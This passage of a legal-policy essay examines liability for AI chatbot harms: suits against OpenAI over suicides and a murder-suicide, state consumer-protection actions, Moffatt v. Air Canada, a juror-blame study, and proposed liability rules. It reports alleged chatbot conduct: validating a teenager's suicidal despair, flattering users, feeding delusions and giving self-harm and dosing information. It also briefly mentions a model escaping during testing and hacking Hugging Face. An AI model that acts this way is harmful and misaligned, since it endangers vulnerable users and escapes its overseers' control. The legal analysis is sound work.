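Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT detected that he was in crisis but validated his despair, encouraged him to withdraw from his family and gave him information about ways to harm himself. Their claims include design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, according to Husch Blackwell's *Emerging Legal Challenges*.

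In its reply, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. It also cited a clause under which people use the service at their own risk. A similar clause defeated Mortenson's claim over a bad bid, but courts are much less willing to enforce such clauses when someone has died.

By early 2026 other families and users had brought similar cases. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court agreed on 3 February to coordinate twelve of them, including the Raines'. Lanier's firm was among those that requested coordination. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case until a new judge could take over, but coordination lets plaintiffs share the cost of reading OpenAI's records, as the Toyota plaintiffs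 shared the cost of reading Toyota's code.

The plaintiffs' lawyers say that several features of ChatGPT made users psychologically dependent:

- a memory that stored intimate personal details
- mannerisms that imitated human empathy
- a tendency to flatter users and agree with them
- replies that kept conversations going
- availability at any hour, which could displace friends and family

The lawyers frame the cases this way to keep them on the product side of Conway's line. But some features are easier to separate from speech than others. Memory resembles a component that OpenAI could switch off or limit, whereas flattery is a pattern in what ChatGPT says, so OpenAI could argue that a claim about flattery is really about expression.

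Causation will also be difficult to prove. The plaintiffs have better records than Jean Bookout's lawyers had, because a saved conversation shows exactly what the software did. But they must still prove what the user would have done if the chatbot had responded differently. The Raines would need to give a jury evidence that a safer design, perhaps one that ended such conversations or alerted a parent, would probably have saved their son.

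The later cases cover a wider range of harm. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits in October. One is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived but say ChatGPT caused their psychosis. Their claims may be harder to win because American tort law, unlike the new European directive, has traditionally restricted compensation for psychological harm without a physical injury.

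Another family sued that month over the death of a woman with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The case could be a harder test of the line between defect and expression than *Garcia*, because the parents' complaint is about the advice itself and an age check would not have helped an adult. But a patient might follow a personalised dosing schedule step by step, as a pilot follows a chart, which makes it less like a general book about medicine.

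### When a user harms someone else

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Lawyers for both estates allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Adams had no contract with OpenAI, so its terms of use could not bind her. Her estate's lawsuit is among the twelve coordinated cases, while his is in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss his estate's case because of the parallel one, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Seeborg ruled only on where the dispute should proceed, not on whether OpenAI was at fault.

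A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

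Precedent favours OpenAI, including the rulings for ammunition and fertiliser makers. Courts usually require a special relationship before they make one person responsible for controlling or warning about another. But a bullet manufacturer has no contact with the gunman, whereas ChatGPT exchanges messages with its users and OpenAI can scan them for signs of danger. The contents of the gunman's conversations could therefore matter a great deal, as the landlord's knowledge did in *Kline*. OpenAI's argument would be strong if he asked only ordinary questions about guns or the campus, but much weaker if he described an attack.

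A duty to warn might also lead developers that fear liability to report thousands of harmless users to the police, since many people write about violence because they are angry or are writing a novel. A court could reduce this problem by requiring the chatbot to respond more safely without requiring OpenAI to report anyone.

### The states sue

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Stan reports that Florida's attorney general wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable and that the penalties could reach billions of dollars. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits that share long identical passages.

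These eight cases are mainly about deception. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states cite examples involving suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents, after the Hugging Face break-in.

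In a consumer protection case, the state has to show that the company misled people. It generally doesn't have to show that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death, which are obstacles for a grieving family that sues. Poor tax advice could support such a case even though the customer's loss is purely financial. But penalties usually go to the state, so a win might not compensate anyone ChatGPT had harmed.

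In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups ask a court to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that they rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. That law allows a court to order a business to stop an unfair practice, but private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of it. A future danger to everyone does not easily meet that test. The judge would also have to decide which models count as too advanced, a question that courts usually leave to legislators.

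By early December 2026, no AI developer had lost a trial over harm caused by a chatbot. OpenAI had won one case without a trial. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money, and Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the story. The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or that Walters had suffered any loss. The ruling gives little guidance on a case like the Raines', in which a user who allegedly trusted the chatbot died.

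### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision against a deployer comes from Canada and concerns a few hundred dollars. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within that period, but the airline refused the discount because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that explained this.

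In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

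Moffatt won in negligence even though the loss was purely financial. Negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it, is an old exception to the economic loss rule, and American law has a version of it. Moffatt did not need to explain how the chatbot worked or why it had made the mistake. The chatbot's developer was not a party to the case. If Air Canada had bought the chatbot from a supplier, its chance of recovering the money from that supplier would have depended on their contract.

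The decision has limited value as a precedent because it came from British Columbia's online small-claims tribunal, whose decisions bind no court, and because Air Canada had not supplied the relevant part of its contract with Moffatt. Still, an American court seems unlikely to let a business escape responsibility by treating its own software as an independent person.

### Whom jurors blame

A court cannot make a chatbot pay damages, though jurors may feel that the AI itself is at fault. If a jury divides responsibility by percentage, as it did in *Benavides*, it must assign to people or companies any share of the blame it would have given the AI.

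Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested where it goes. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and taught them a simple version of legal fault. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, in all of which the victim had lost $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of which uses AI. A scammer plays one of the recordings to her husband and demands a ransom.
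- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with kidney disease follows an AI diet plan that a friend gave him, ignores its advice to consult a doctor, and ends up in hospital because the friend also told him to fast.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for other users.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes his neighbour's business records from their shared server.

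The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that developed and deployed it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. They blamed it in nearly 40% of their answers about the manuscript and the lost data, where the AI had helped cause the harm. The figures were 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet plan.

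Three participants happened to give the same first answer about the manuscript, then moved the AI's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

A gave the AI's whole share to the company. B divided it among everyone in proportion to their existing blame. C put much more on the victim and the user, and reduced the company's share. If each defendant paid only its own part, the company would owe $55,000 under A, $47,000 under B and $30,000 under C. If the user had no money, the victim would receive only that amount.

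Nguyen and colleagues call this shift "blame leakage". Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) then increased the share of the victim, the user or both by more than a small margin. Much of that increase was proportional, as in B's answer, and courts usually divide the share of a defendant who can't pay in a similar way. In 26 of 95 answers (27%), the victim or the user received more blame than a proportional division would have given them.

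The lower figure is more useful. Counting all 71 answers as leakage assumes that the company should have absorbed the AI's entire share. That is reasonable when the company's system deleted the files, but not when its diet plan was safe and the friend's advice caused the injury. About a quarter of the 97 answers came from the kidnapping and diet cases, in which the facts did not show that the company's system had contributed to the loss.

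In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how their percentages would affect the money. Some saw rules with a threshold, such as one that makes a defendant liable for the whole award once its share reaches 51%. This tested whether people would adjust their findings to help the victim. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned about it. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, and justified the change by assuming that the company had assured the user that uploaded files were safe.

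Nguyen and colleagues use these results to argue for joint and several liability among companies and users who handle generative AI carelessly. They think jurors would rarely invent fault to make a company pay for a user who has no money. The rule would not help when jurors shifted blame to the victim, because that reduces the award itself. The evidence about jurors is also weaker than the small number of crossings suggests. For the 51% rule, the results are compatible with anything from a slight shift against victims to a 15-point rise in findings that favour them.

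The participants were not much like a real jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree and experience of online studies. They read one paragraph about each case, heard no lawyers or witnesses, and worked alone, whereas real jurors deliberate as a group. Every participant could also assign the AI a percentage of the blame from the start, which nobody first invites real jurors to do. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who never had that option would have blamed the victim any less.

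The cases also differed from most of those against OpenAI. None involved a death or a vulnerable user. The same company had both developed and deployed the AI, so the results don't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a deployer. The victims of the scam, the leak and the deleted files had no physical injury, so in a real court the economic loss rule might have ended some of their claims before a jury heard them.

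## Do the old arguments for sparing software makers apply to AI developers?

Courts have not yet decided how much AI developers owe the people their systems harm, and developers can use arguments that software companies have made since the 1970s. Some fit AI better than they fit older software, such as accounting programs, and others fit it worse.

Most popular chatbots are hosted, which means they run on the developer's computers and customers reach them over the internet. The developer can therefore keep records, watch for misuse and correct a fault for every customer at once. Timberline could do none of this with a program on a contractor's computer. But an AI model's behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of data rather than from rules written line by line, so the developer often can't say why the model gave a bad answer. Customers also use the same model for thousands of tasks,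 many of which the developer never tested.

### Errors are unavoidable

Even Kaner admitted that nobody knew how to write a program without defects. The point is stronger for AI because, while a programmer can correct a wrong formula, a developer who finds a wrong answer may have to retrain the model or add a filter, and either can cause new errors. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) adds that it may be unclear whether careless development caused a particular injury or whether even a very good system would sometimes fail that way.

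But many of the harmful errors in the software cases were avoidable. AECL left out safety interlocks that it had used on an earlier machine. Timberline knew about its bug before Mortenson ordered the program. Negligence law has only ever required precautions that are worth their cost, not perfect code.

A court can apply that test to an AI system's error rate without explaining any single answer. Suppose people ask a chatbot five million questions a year about medicine doses, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, or 500 a year. If 1% of those answers lead to an injury, and each injury costs $100,000, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. A filter that catches 40% of the dangerous answers would prevent $200,000 of that loss. If the filter costs $150,000, a developer that leaves it out is negligent under the test. The developer of a hosted model can estimate these rates from its own records,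 which most software companies could not do in the 1990s.

The five victims might still lose. Each could show only a 40% chance that the filter would have caught the answer they received, and courts normally require more than 50%. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice. If a doctor's carelessness deprives a patient of a 40% chance of avoiding harm, some courts award 40% of the loss. Each of the five would then receive $40,000, and the total of $200,000 would match the loss that the filter could have prevented. However, some states reject this rule even in cases against doctors.

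Errors are inevitable, which is a good reason not to make developers pay for every wrong answer, but it does not excuse a developer that skips an effective precaution.

### No standard of care exists

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because it is hard to say what a careful developer does. The same difficulty led courts to reject malpractice claims, but ordinary negligence doesn't depend on a licensed profession. Judge Learned Hand decided that a barge should have had an attendant without relying on a code of professional conduct. In *Bookout*, jurors heard engineers criticise Toyota's code and found that the company had shown reckless disregard.

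AI makes the question harder in one respect, because good practice changes within months. A safeguard that few developers used in January may be routine by December, and a jury has to judge a developer by what the developer could have known when it acted. Some uses, such as an AI agent negotiating with another company's agent, are so new that no normal practice exists.

In another respect the question has become easier, because organisations have written much more about careful AI development than programmers in the 1970s had about their own work. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for managing AI risks. Its accompanying guidance covers, for example, how to document the risks of technology bought from other companies. The guidance deals mainly with procedures, so a jury couldn't use it to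 decide how many dangerous answers are too many. But large developers also publish safety policies and test results. A victim could point to a test that a developer promised to run and didn't, or to a missing safeguard that all its competitors used.

This might encourage developers to promise less. Courts can limit that effect by treating a company's own policy as evidence of what was practical, not as the legal standard.

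Ball's own proposals undermine the claim that no standard is possible. As one compromise, he suggests that companies or an independent body set best practices for security and risk, and that developers who follow them receive a safe harbour. If experts can agree on such a list, they can also explain it to a jury. The argument still has some force for new uses of AI, but it is weaker overall than it was for programming in the 1970s.

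### Contracts divide the risk better

Two companies can agree which of them bears a risk and set the price to match. The Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *East River*, and Easterbrook extended it to ordinary customers in *ProCD*. AI developers' contracts are much like the old software licences. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers accept the service "as is", with no promise that its answers are accurate.

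| | OpenAI, individual users | Anthropic, individual users | Anthropic, business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on what the customer can recover | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' fees |
| Outsiders' claims that the developer agrees to cover | None | None | Intellectual property claims |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer agrees to cover | Claims arising from use by a business | Claims arising from any customer's use | Claims over the customer's data or prohibited uses |

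If an AI agent sends $5,000 to the wrong account, a customer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI (4.8% of the loss) or $120 from Anthropic (2.4%). OpenAI's users also agree to settle most disputes by private arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days, and give up the right to join a class action. Lawyers therefore can't easily combine thousands of small losses into one case worth bringing.

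These limits apply only as far as the law allows, so they may not hold when a consumer is physically injured. The clause that makes Anthropic's individual customers cover outsiders' claims is also open to challenge. A court might well refuse to make a customer with a $20 subscription pay for an outsider's injury if Anthropic's own carelessness caused it.

Anthropic states in its consumer terms that it would not offer the service without these limits. But developers accept some open-ended risks when those risks matter enough to business customers. Anthropic promises to defend those customers if an outsider claims that the AI's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property rights, and the 12-month cap doesn't apply to that promise. It makes no such promise to a hospital whose patient is injured. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a similar intellectual property commitment,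 with exceptions.

Ball would rely on contracts even more. He imagines AI systems negotiating separate terms for each commercial use, so a florist might get generous protection and a hospital much less. The contracts could include compensation for bystanders, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. In return, developers would be protected from tort claims. He doesn't think this system could handle catastrophes.

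A reader replied to Ball's essay that the hardest cases involve people who have no contract with the developer. Leaving the loss with a bystander is as much a policy choice as making a careless developer pay, and the bystander could not have made the system safer. The reader is right, because a developer and its customer have little reason to be generous to a stranger unless the law would otherwise make them pay. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after his conversations with ChatGPT, had no chance to bargain with OpenAI.

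Courts have occasionally protected people who weren't party to the contract. IAPP reports that after a data breach at the hotel chain Marriott, a federal judge found that its technology contractor, Accenture, had its own duty of care to Marriott's customers. Accenture had been closely involved in running the compromised systems for years. An AI developer that only sells access to a general model is less involved in each customer's business, but it runs the model that produces the harmful answer.

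Contract remains a sensible way to divide financial losses between companies that can negotiate. It does little to justify holding consumers to standard terms they can't change, and it doesn't justify denying compensation to people who were never party to the contract.

### Someone else caused the harm

A developer can fairly object to paying for other people's recklessness or crimes. Herbosch gives the examples of a doctor who relies on a chatbot instead of medical judgement and a person who replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite clear warnings. He thinks that the better users can understand the risks, the more responsibility they should bear, partly because developers might otherwise withhold imperfect but useful tools.

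In the software cases, a user's mistake normally reduced the developer's share of the blame without removing it. American Airlines bore 75% of the fault for the Cali crash, and McGee bore 67% in *Benavides*. A crime gave the developer a stronger defence than a mistake did.

That defence is weaker for a hosted model because the developer remains involved. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking its rules, whereas an ammunition maker can't disable a bullet it has sold. But it can be hard to know when to suspend an account, because a criminal can divide a plan into innocent-looking questions, and close monitoring would intrude on millions of ordinary users. It would be reasonable to hold a developer responsible for carelessly ignoring clear signs of danger, but not for every crime committed with its model.

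A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can't monitor or withdraw the copies, and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. IAPP notes that a software vendor is less likely to be liable after a customer makes substantial changes. But the developer knows in advance that it won't be able to correct its mistakes later, which is a reason to take more care before the release.

Agents raise a different difficulty, because people use them largely to avoid supervising every step. OpenAI's service terms, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for what their agents do and require them to supervise agents in a way that suits the task. This is fair if an agent asks its user to approve one purchase. But if an agent takes 2,000 actions overnight, checking each one for 30 seconds would take nearly 17 hours. The jury in *Benavides* faced a similar problem with Autopilot.

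Some evidence suggests that users become less careful when they can sue the manufacturer. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most product liability claims against makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. An aircraft's design doesn't change when it turns 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age is probably due to its owners and pilots.

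In a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, Helland and Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely once owners lost the right to sue. Owners flew the exempt aircraft less, including at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013) quotes a later estimate that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, largely because of modest changes in how much people flew and how they flew.

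Pilots are unusual users, though. They are trained, they can decide not to fly, and they may die if they make a mistake. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditors, attributes more than two thirds of accidents in this kind of flying to pilot error. A software company that uses AI agents is in a somewhat similar position, since it can test their code and limit their access, but a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot is not. The study also compared aircraft whose designs were already fixed, so it can't show how much care manufacturers would take over a new design if they no longer expected lawsuits.

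The evidence supports reducing an award when a capable user was careless, as comparative fault already does, but not giving the developer a complete defence.

### Liability would ruin developers

A single fault in a widely used program can cost customers far more than most software companies could pay, as the CrowdStrike outage did. The danger may be greater with AI because many businesses build their products on the same few models.

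The software record contains little direct evidence on whether liability would ruin developers, because licences and the economic loss rule prevented most of the lawsuits that might have done so. Companies that put software in cars and aircraft did face injury claims, and they continued to face them without abandoning software.

The largest AI developers can afford substantial awards. Google and Meta make tens of billions of dollars in profit a year. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a group of authors' copyright lawsuit, about six times what the jury ordered Tesla to pay in *Benavides*. An ordinary injury verdict would not threaten companies of this size, although thousands of them might.

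A start-up is much less able to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company with $2 million in assets builds a medical app on another developer's model, and the app causes $10 million in injuries. Without insurance, the company would go bankrupt, and the victims would receive at most 20% of their losses unless they could also recover money from the model's developer.

Insurance for AI harm is becoming less dependable. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If an insurer adds one to a company's general liability policy, the policy no longer covers injuries or property damage that arise from generative AI. This strengthens the case that small developers could not bear full liability. But the same exclusions can apply to the shops and clinics that use AI, which weakens the argument in *East River*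 that customers can protect themselves with insurance. Insurers may lack enough past claims to set a price, so an exclusion doesn't prove that a risk is uninsurable.

Unpaid open-source authors have the best case for protection. They earn nothing from their users, usually have no insurance and can't recall copies of their work. But some of the companies that give AI models away are very rich, so an exemption should depend on whether the release is part of a business, as it does in the new European directive, and not just on whether the model is free.

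No developer could pay for a true catastrophe, which weakens its financial reason to prevent one. Suppose a company worth $2 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the owners can lose only the company, so their expected loss is $20 million. They would have no financial reason to spend $50 million to remove the risk. Ball also doubts that liability alone does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about losses that large. He suggests a collective insurance scheme like the one for American nuclear power.

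The risk that liability could ruin a developer is a reason to require insurance, cap damages in some cases and exempt volunteers, but it doesn't justify sparing a company that can easily pay for an injury.

### Liability slows innovation

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025), Ball makes a historical case for limited liability. He points out that Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media all had some protection from lawsuits, and he thinks software benefited most. In his view, software has been the main source of American innovation and growth for at least two decades, and tort liability could bring that progress "to a dramatic halt".

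The timing fits his theory. American software companies grew enormously while their licences protected them from liability, and a start-up could release an unfinished program and improve it as users complained. But the companies also had a large home market, plenty of investment and products that cost almost nothing to copy. Nobody can rerun the last 40 years under a different liability rule to find out how much each of these contributed.

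Ball's examples are also selective. Cars, drugs and medical devices improved greatly while their makers faced product liability. Some of the protected industries have other ways to compensate victims. American launch companies generally have to insure against damage to outsiders, and people seriously injured by Covid vaccines can apply to a federal programme. Software in cars and aircraft is a partial comparison, since it never had the same protection from injury claims, yet manufacturers kept adding more of it. Ball is unsure how long AI developers should keep their protection, though he would defend it for ordinary software.

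Economists have better evidence from medicine. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies implants such as artificial joints and heart valves. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer. Patients with silicone breast implants also sued suppliers. Implants were a small part of these suppliers' sales, and many stopped selling to makers of every kind of implant.

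Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers. Polymer patents did not decline significantly, even at DuPont, so the damage fell on the suppliers' customers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

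This warning is the most relevant to AI, which Galasso and Luo mention as a field where the same thing could happen. A developer that sells one model to thousands of start-ups might refuse to serve medical companies if it had to pay whenever one of them went bankrupt. The concern is more than theoretical because Judge Conway let Garcia sue Google as a component supplier.

But the comparison has limits. DuPont sold a raw material and left the testing to implant makers, whereas an AI developer largely determines how its model behaves and can keep correcting it. AI developers may also earn too much from medicine to leave. OpenAI already sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare. And we can't tell from the fall in patents how many of the lost implants would have been safe. A rule based on the 1998 exemption would make sense for a developer whose model worked properly inside a badly designed app,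 but not for one whose model gave the dangerous answer.

An earlier study by the same economists, Galasso and Luo's *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016), points in the opposite direction. It examined state laws that capped damages for harms such as pain and suffering between 1985 and 2005. States with these caps had about 14% fewer patents for medical instruments, and most of the effect appeared after five years. The decline was concentrated in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery. The economists argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make treatment safer, so caps reduce demand for those devices.

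The AI equivalent would be a hospital paying more for a reliable model, or for a tool that checks the model's answers, because it expects to be liable for mistakes. But that would be an effect of holding deployers liable, and it depends on customers being able to tell which model is safer. The study can't show what would happen if developers became easier to sue.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) provides direct evidence on manufacturers, covering 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. Its competitors slowed down too, but by less. The effect did not spread to other categories and disappeared soon after the lawsuits ended. The companies did not file fewer patents, and the devices they introduced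 during and after the lawsuits were safer.

For device makers, the delay was limited and may have made products safer. A similar delay could harm AI developers more. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, longer than ChatGPT had been on the market by 2026. A general-purpose model also doesn't fit into one category, so a case about companionship or medical advice might affect the whole product. One reason for the delays is that lawyers may use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. A similar fear could discourage an AI developer from quickly correcting a hosted model, even though the ability to do so is one of the model's main safety advantages.

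The 1994 aircraft law is often cited to show what happens when liability is reduced. A chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) blamed liability costs for nearly ending the production of light aircraft and keeping safer designs off the market. According to GAO, American manufacturers shipped 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994. Shipments then tripled to 2,816 in 2000. Warwick, an aviation journalist, reported manufacturers' own figures showing a 150% rise in research spending over the law's first five years.

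Even so, shipments in 2000 were only 16% of the 1978 level. Experts consulted by GAO thought the law was the most important reason for the recovery, but they also credited the strong economy and a new way of sharing ownership of business aircraft. *Rhetoric and Reality* (Tarry and Truitt, 1995) warned against treating the industry as a test of tort reform, because interest rates and other changes had also contributed to its decline.

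Before 1994, aircraft makers could be sued over planes built in the 1930s, an unusual burden that AI developers mostly lack. AI developers replace their hosted models every few years or sooner, although copies of a downloadable model may circulate indefinitely. The 1994 law removed about 65% of the existing fleet from liability at once, but it left manufacturers liable for an aircraft's first 18 years. It is therefore evidence for a time limit on claims, but little evidence for or against a general exemption for new products.

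None of these studies concerns software, and they don't all support the same prediction for AI. The risk to innovation seems greatest when a supplier earns little from a market and has to pay for its customers' mistakes. When a company has to pay for defects in a product it designed, lawsuits may delay the next version but also make it safer.

Herbosch's further reason for caution is that early AI systems may produce benefits that neither the developer nor its customers can capture, such as fewer road deaths once driverless cars have improved. If developers paid for all the early accidents but received only part of the eventual benefit, they might invest too little. He therefore thinks society should sometimes bear part of the risk. It could do so through a publicly funded compensation scheme. Simply exempting developers would instead leave injured people to bear the losses from progress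 that benefits everyone else.

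## Which liability rule scholars propose for AI

If AI developers have to pay for some of the harm their systems cause, courts and legislators must choose a rule for when they pay. Scholars' proposals differ most on cases where the developer took reasonable care but its system hurt someone anyway. Some leave the loss with the victim, and others make the developer pay. The proposals also differ on who has to produce the evidence.

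### Negligence with two repairs

Most legal writers on AI have favored a stricter rule than negligence. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence, mainly because it covers so much. The most capable AI systems run on foundation models, which learn from very broad data and can do many kinds of work. These models can cause harm before anyone buys them. A thief may copy one from a poorly secured computer, or one may escape during a test, as an OpenAI model did in 2026 before it hacked into Hugging Face. Negligence law's general duty of reasonable care applies in both cases, while the rules for products and employees have gaps.

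Negligence also has gaps, and Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to fill them. The first concerns financial and emotional harm. If a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer usually has no negligence claim against the developer, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release an agent whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This would create an exception to the economic loss rule. In *East River*, the Supreme Court worried about endless claims. That worry is weaker when the rule covers only conduct resembling fraud or theft, though a single faulty agent could still defraud thousands of people in a day.

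His second change would make carelessness easier to prove. Suppose a chatbot tells a psychotic user that his mother really is plotting against him, and he attacks her. Under what Ramakrishnan calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine, the mother could take her case to a jury without showing which test or safeguard the developer had neglected. The jury could infer carelessness from the chatbot's behaviour, much as the jury in *Bookout* could infer a defect in the Toyota. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

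Courts would need a definition of "malfunction". Ramakrishnan suggests several, including behaviour that would be a crime if a person did it, behaviour that breaks a clear public expectation of safety, and behaviour that the developer itself meant to prevent. The last is easy to apply when a developer has published rules for its model, but it could tempt developers to publish vaguer ones. He would therefore also count behaviour that breaks rules a careful developer would have adopted. The doctrine helps injured people least when the AI's mistake is believable. A chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis has not obviously malfunctioned, so the patient would still have to prove carelessness.

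Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants strict liability, thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worthwhile or a lighter car would have been safer. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to likewise ask whether a developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some failures come from behaviour "that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court could not name a precaution the developer had missed.

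Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous system can itself be careless. A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no AI developer that had answered a lawsuit by saying its model's behaviour was unpredictable. In the Raines' case, for example, OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

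The drug case shows that courts can ask the broader question, but it is an extreme example. If a popular model had a small, unexplained risk, a jury would have to weigh its total benefits against its total dangers, and Weil predicts that courts will avoid doing so. No jury has yet reached a verdict against a chatbot developer that would show which of them is right.

They also disagree about causation. Weil thinks victims will struggle to prove that a skipped test would have prevented their injury. Ramakrishnan expects courts to relax that burden and cites a 1998 federal appeals decision, *Zuchowicz v. United States*. Under that decision, a jury may infer that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. This would help the family of someone whose suicide a chatbot had encouraged, if the developer had skipped tests for that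 behaviour.

Ramakrishnan's most serious worry, which applies to his own rule as well as the others, is that investigating a danger can create evidence against the developer. If somebody is later hurt, the developer's records can show that it knew about the danger, which helps to prove causation and may lead to punitive damages. Negligence law also penalises a developer for missing what it should have discovered, but that is harder to prove when nobody looked.

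Strict liability would not solve this problem and could make it worse. A developer that hosts its model can keep logs that link a cyberattack to the model. If it releases the model for anyone to download, victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Under strict liability, the developer would have a reason to choose the downloadable release, because it owes nothing if nobody can trace the harm. Negligence law creates the same incentive but also penalises the developer for choosing a riskier release without a good reason. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" and that regulators or independent experts must supervise how developers investigate risks.

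### AI developers as professionals

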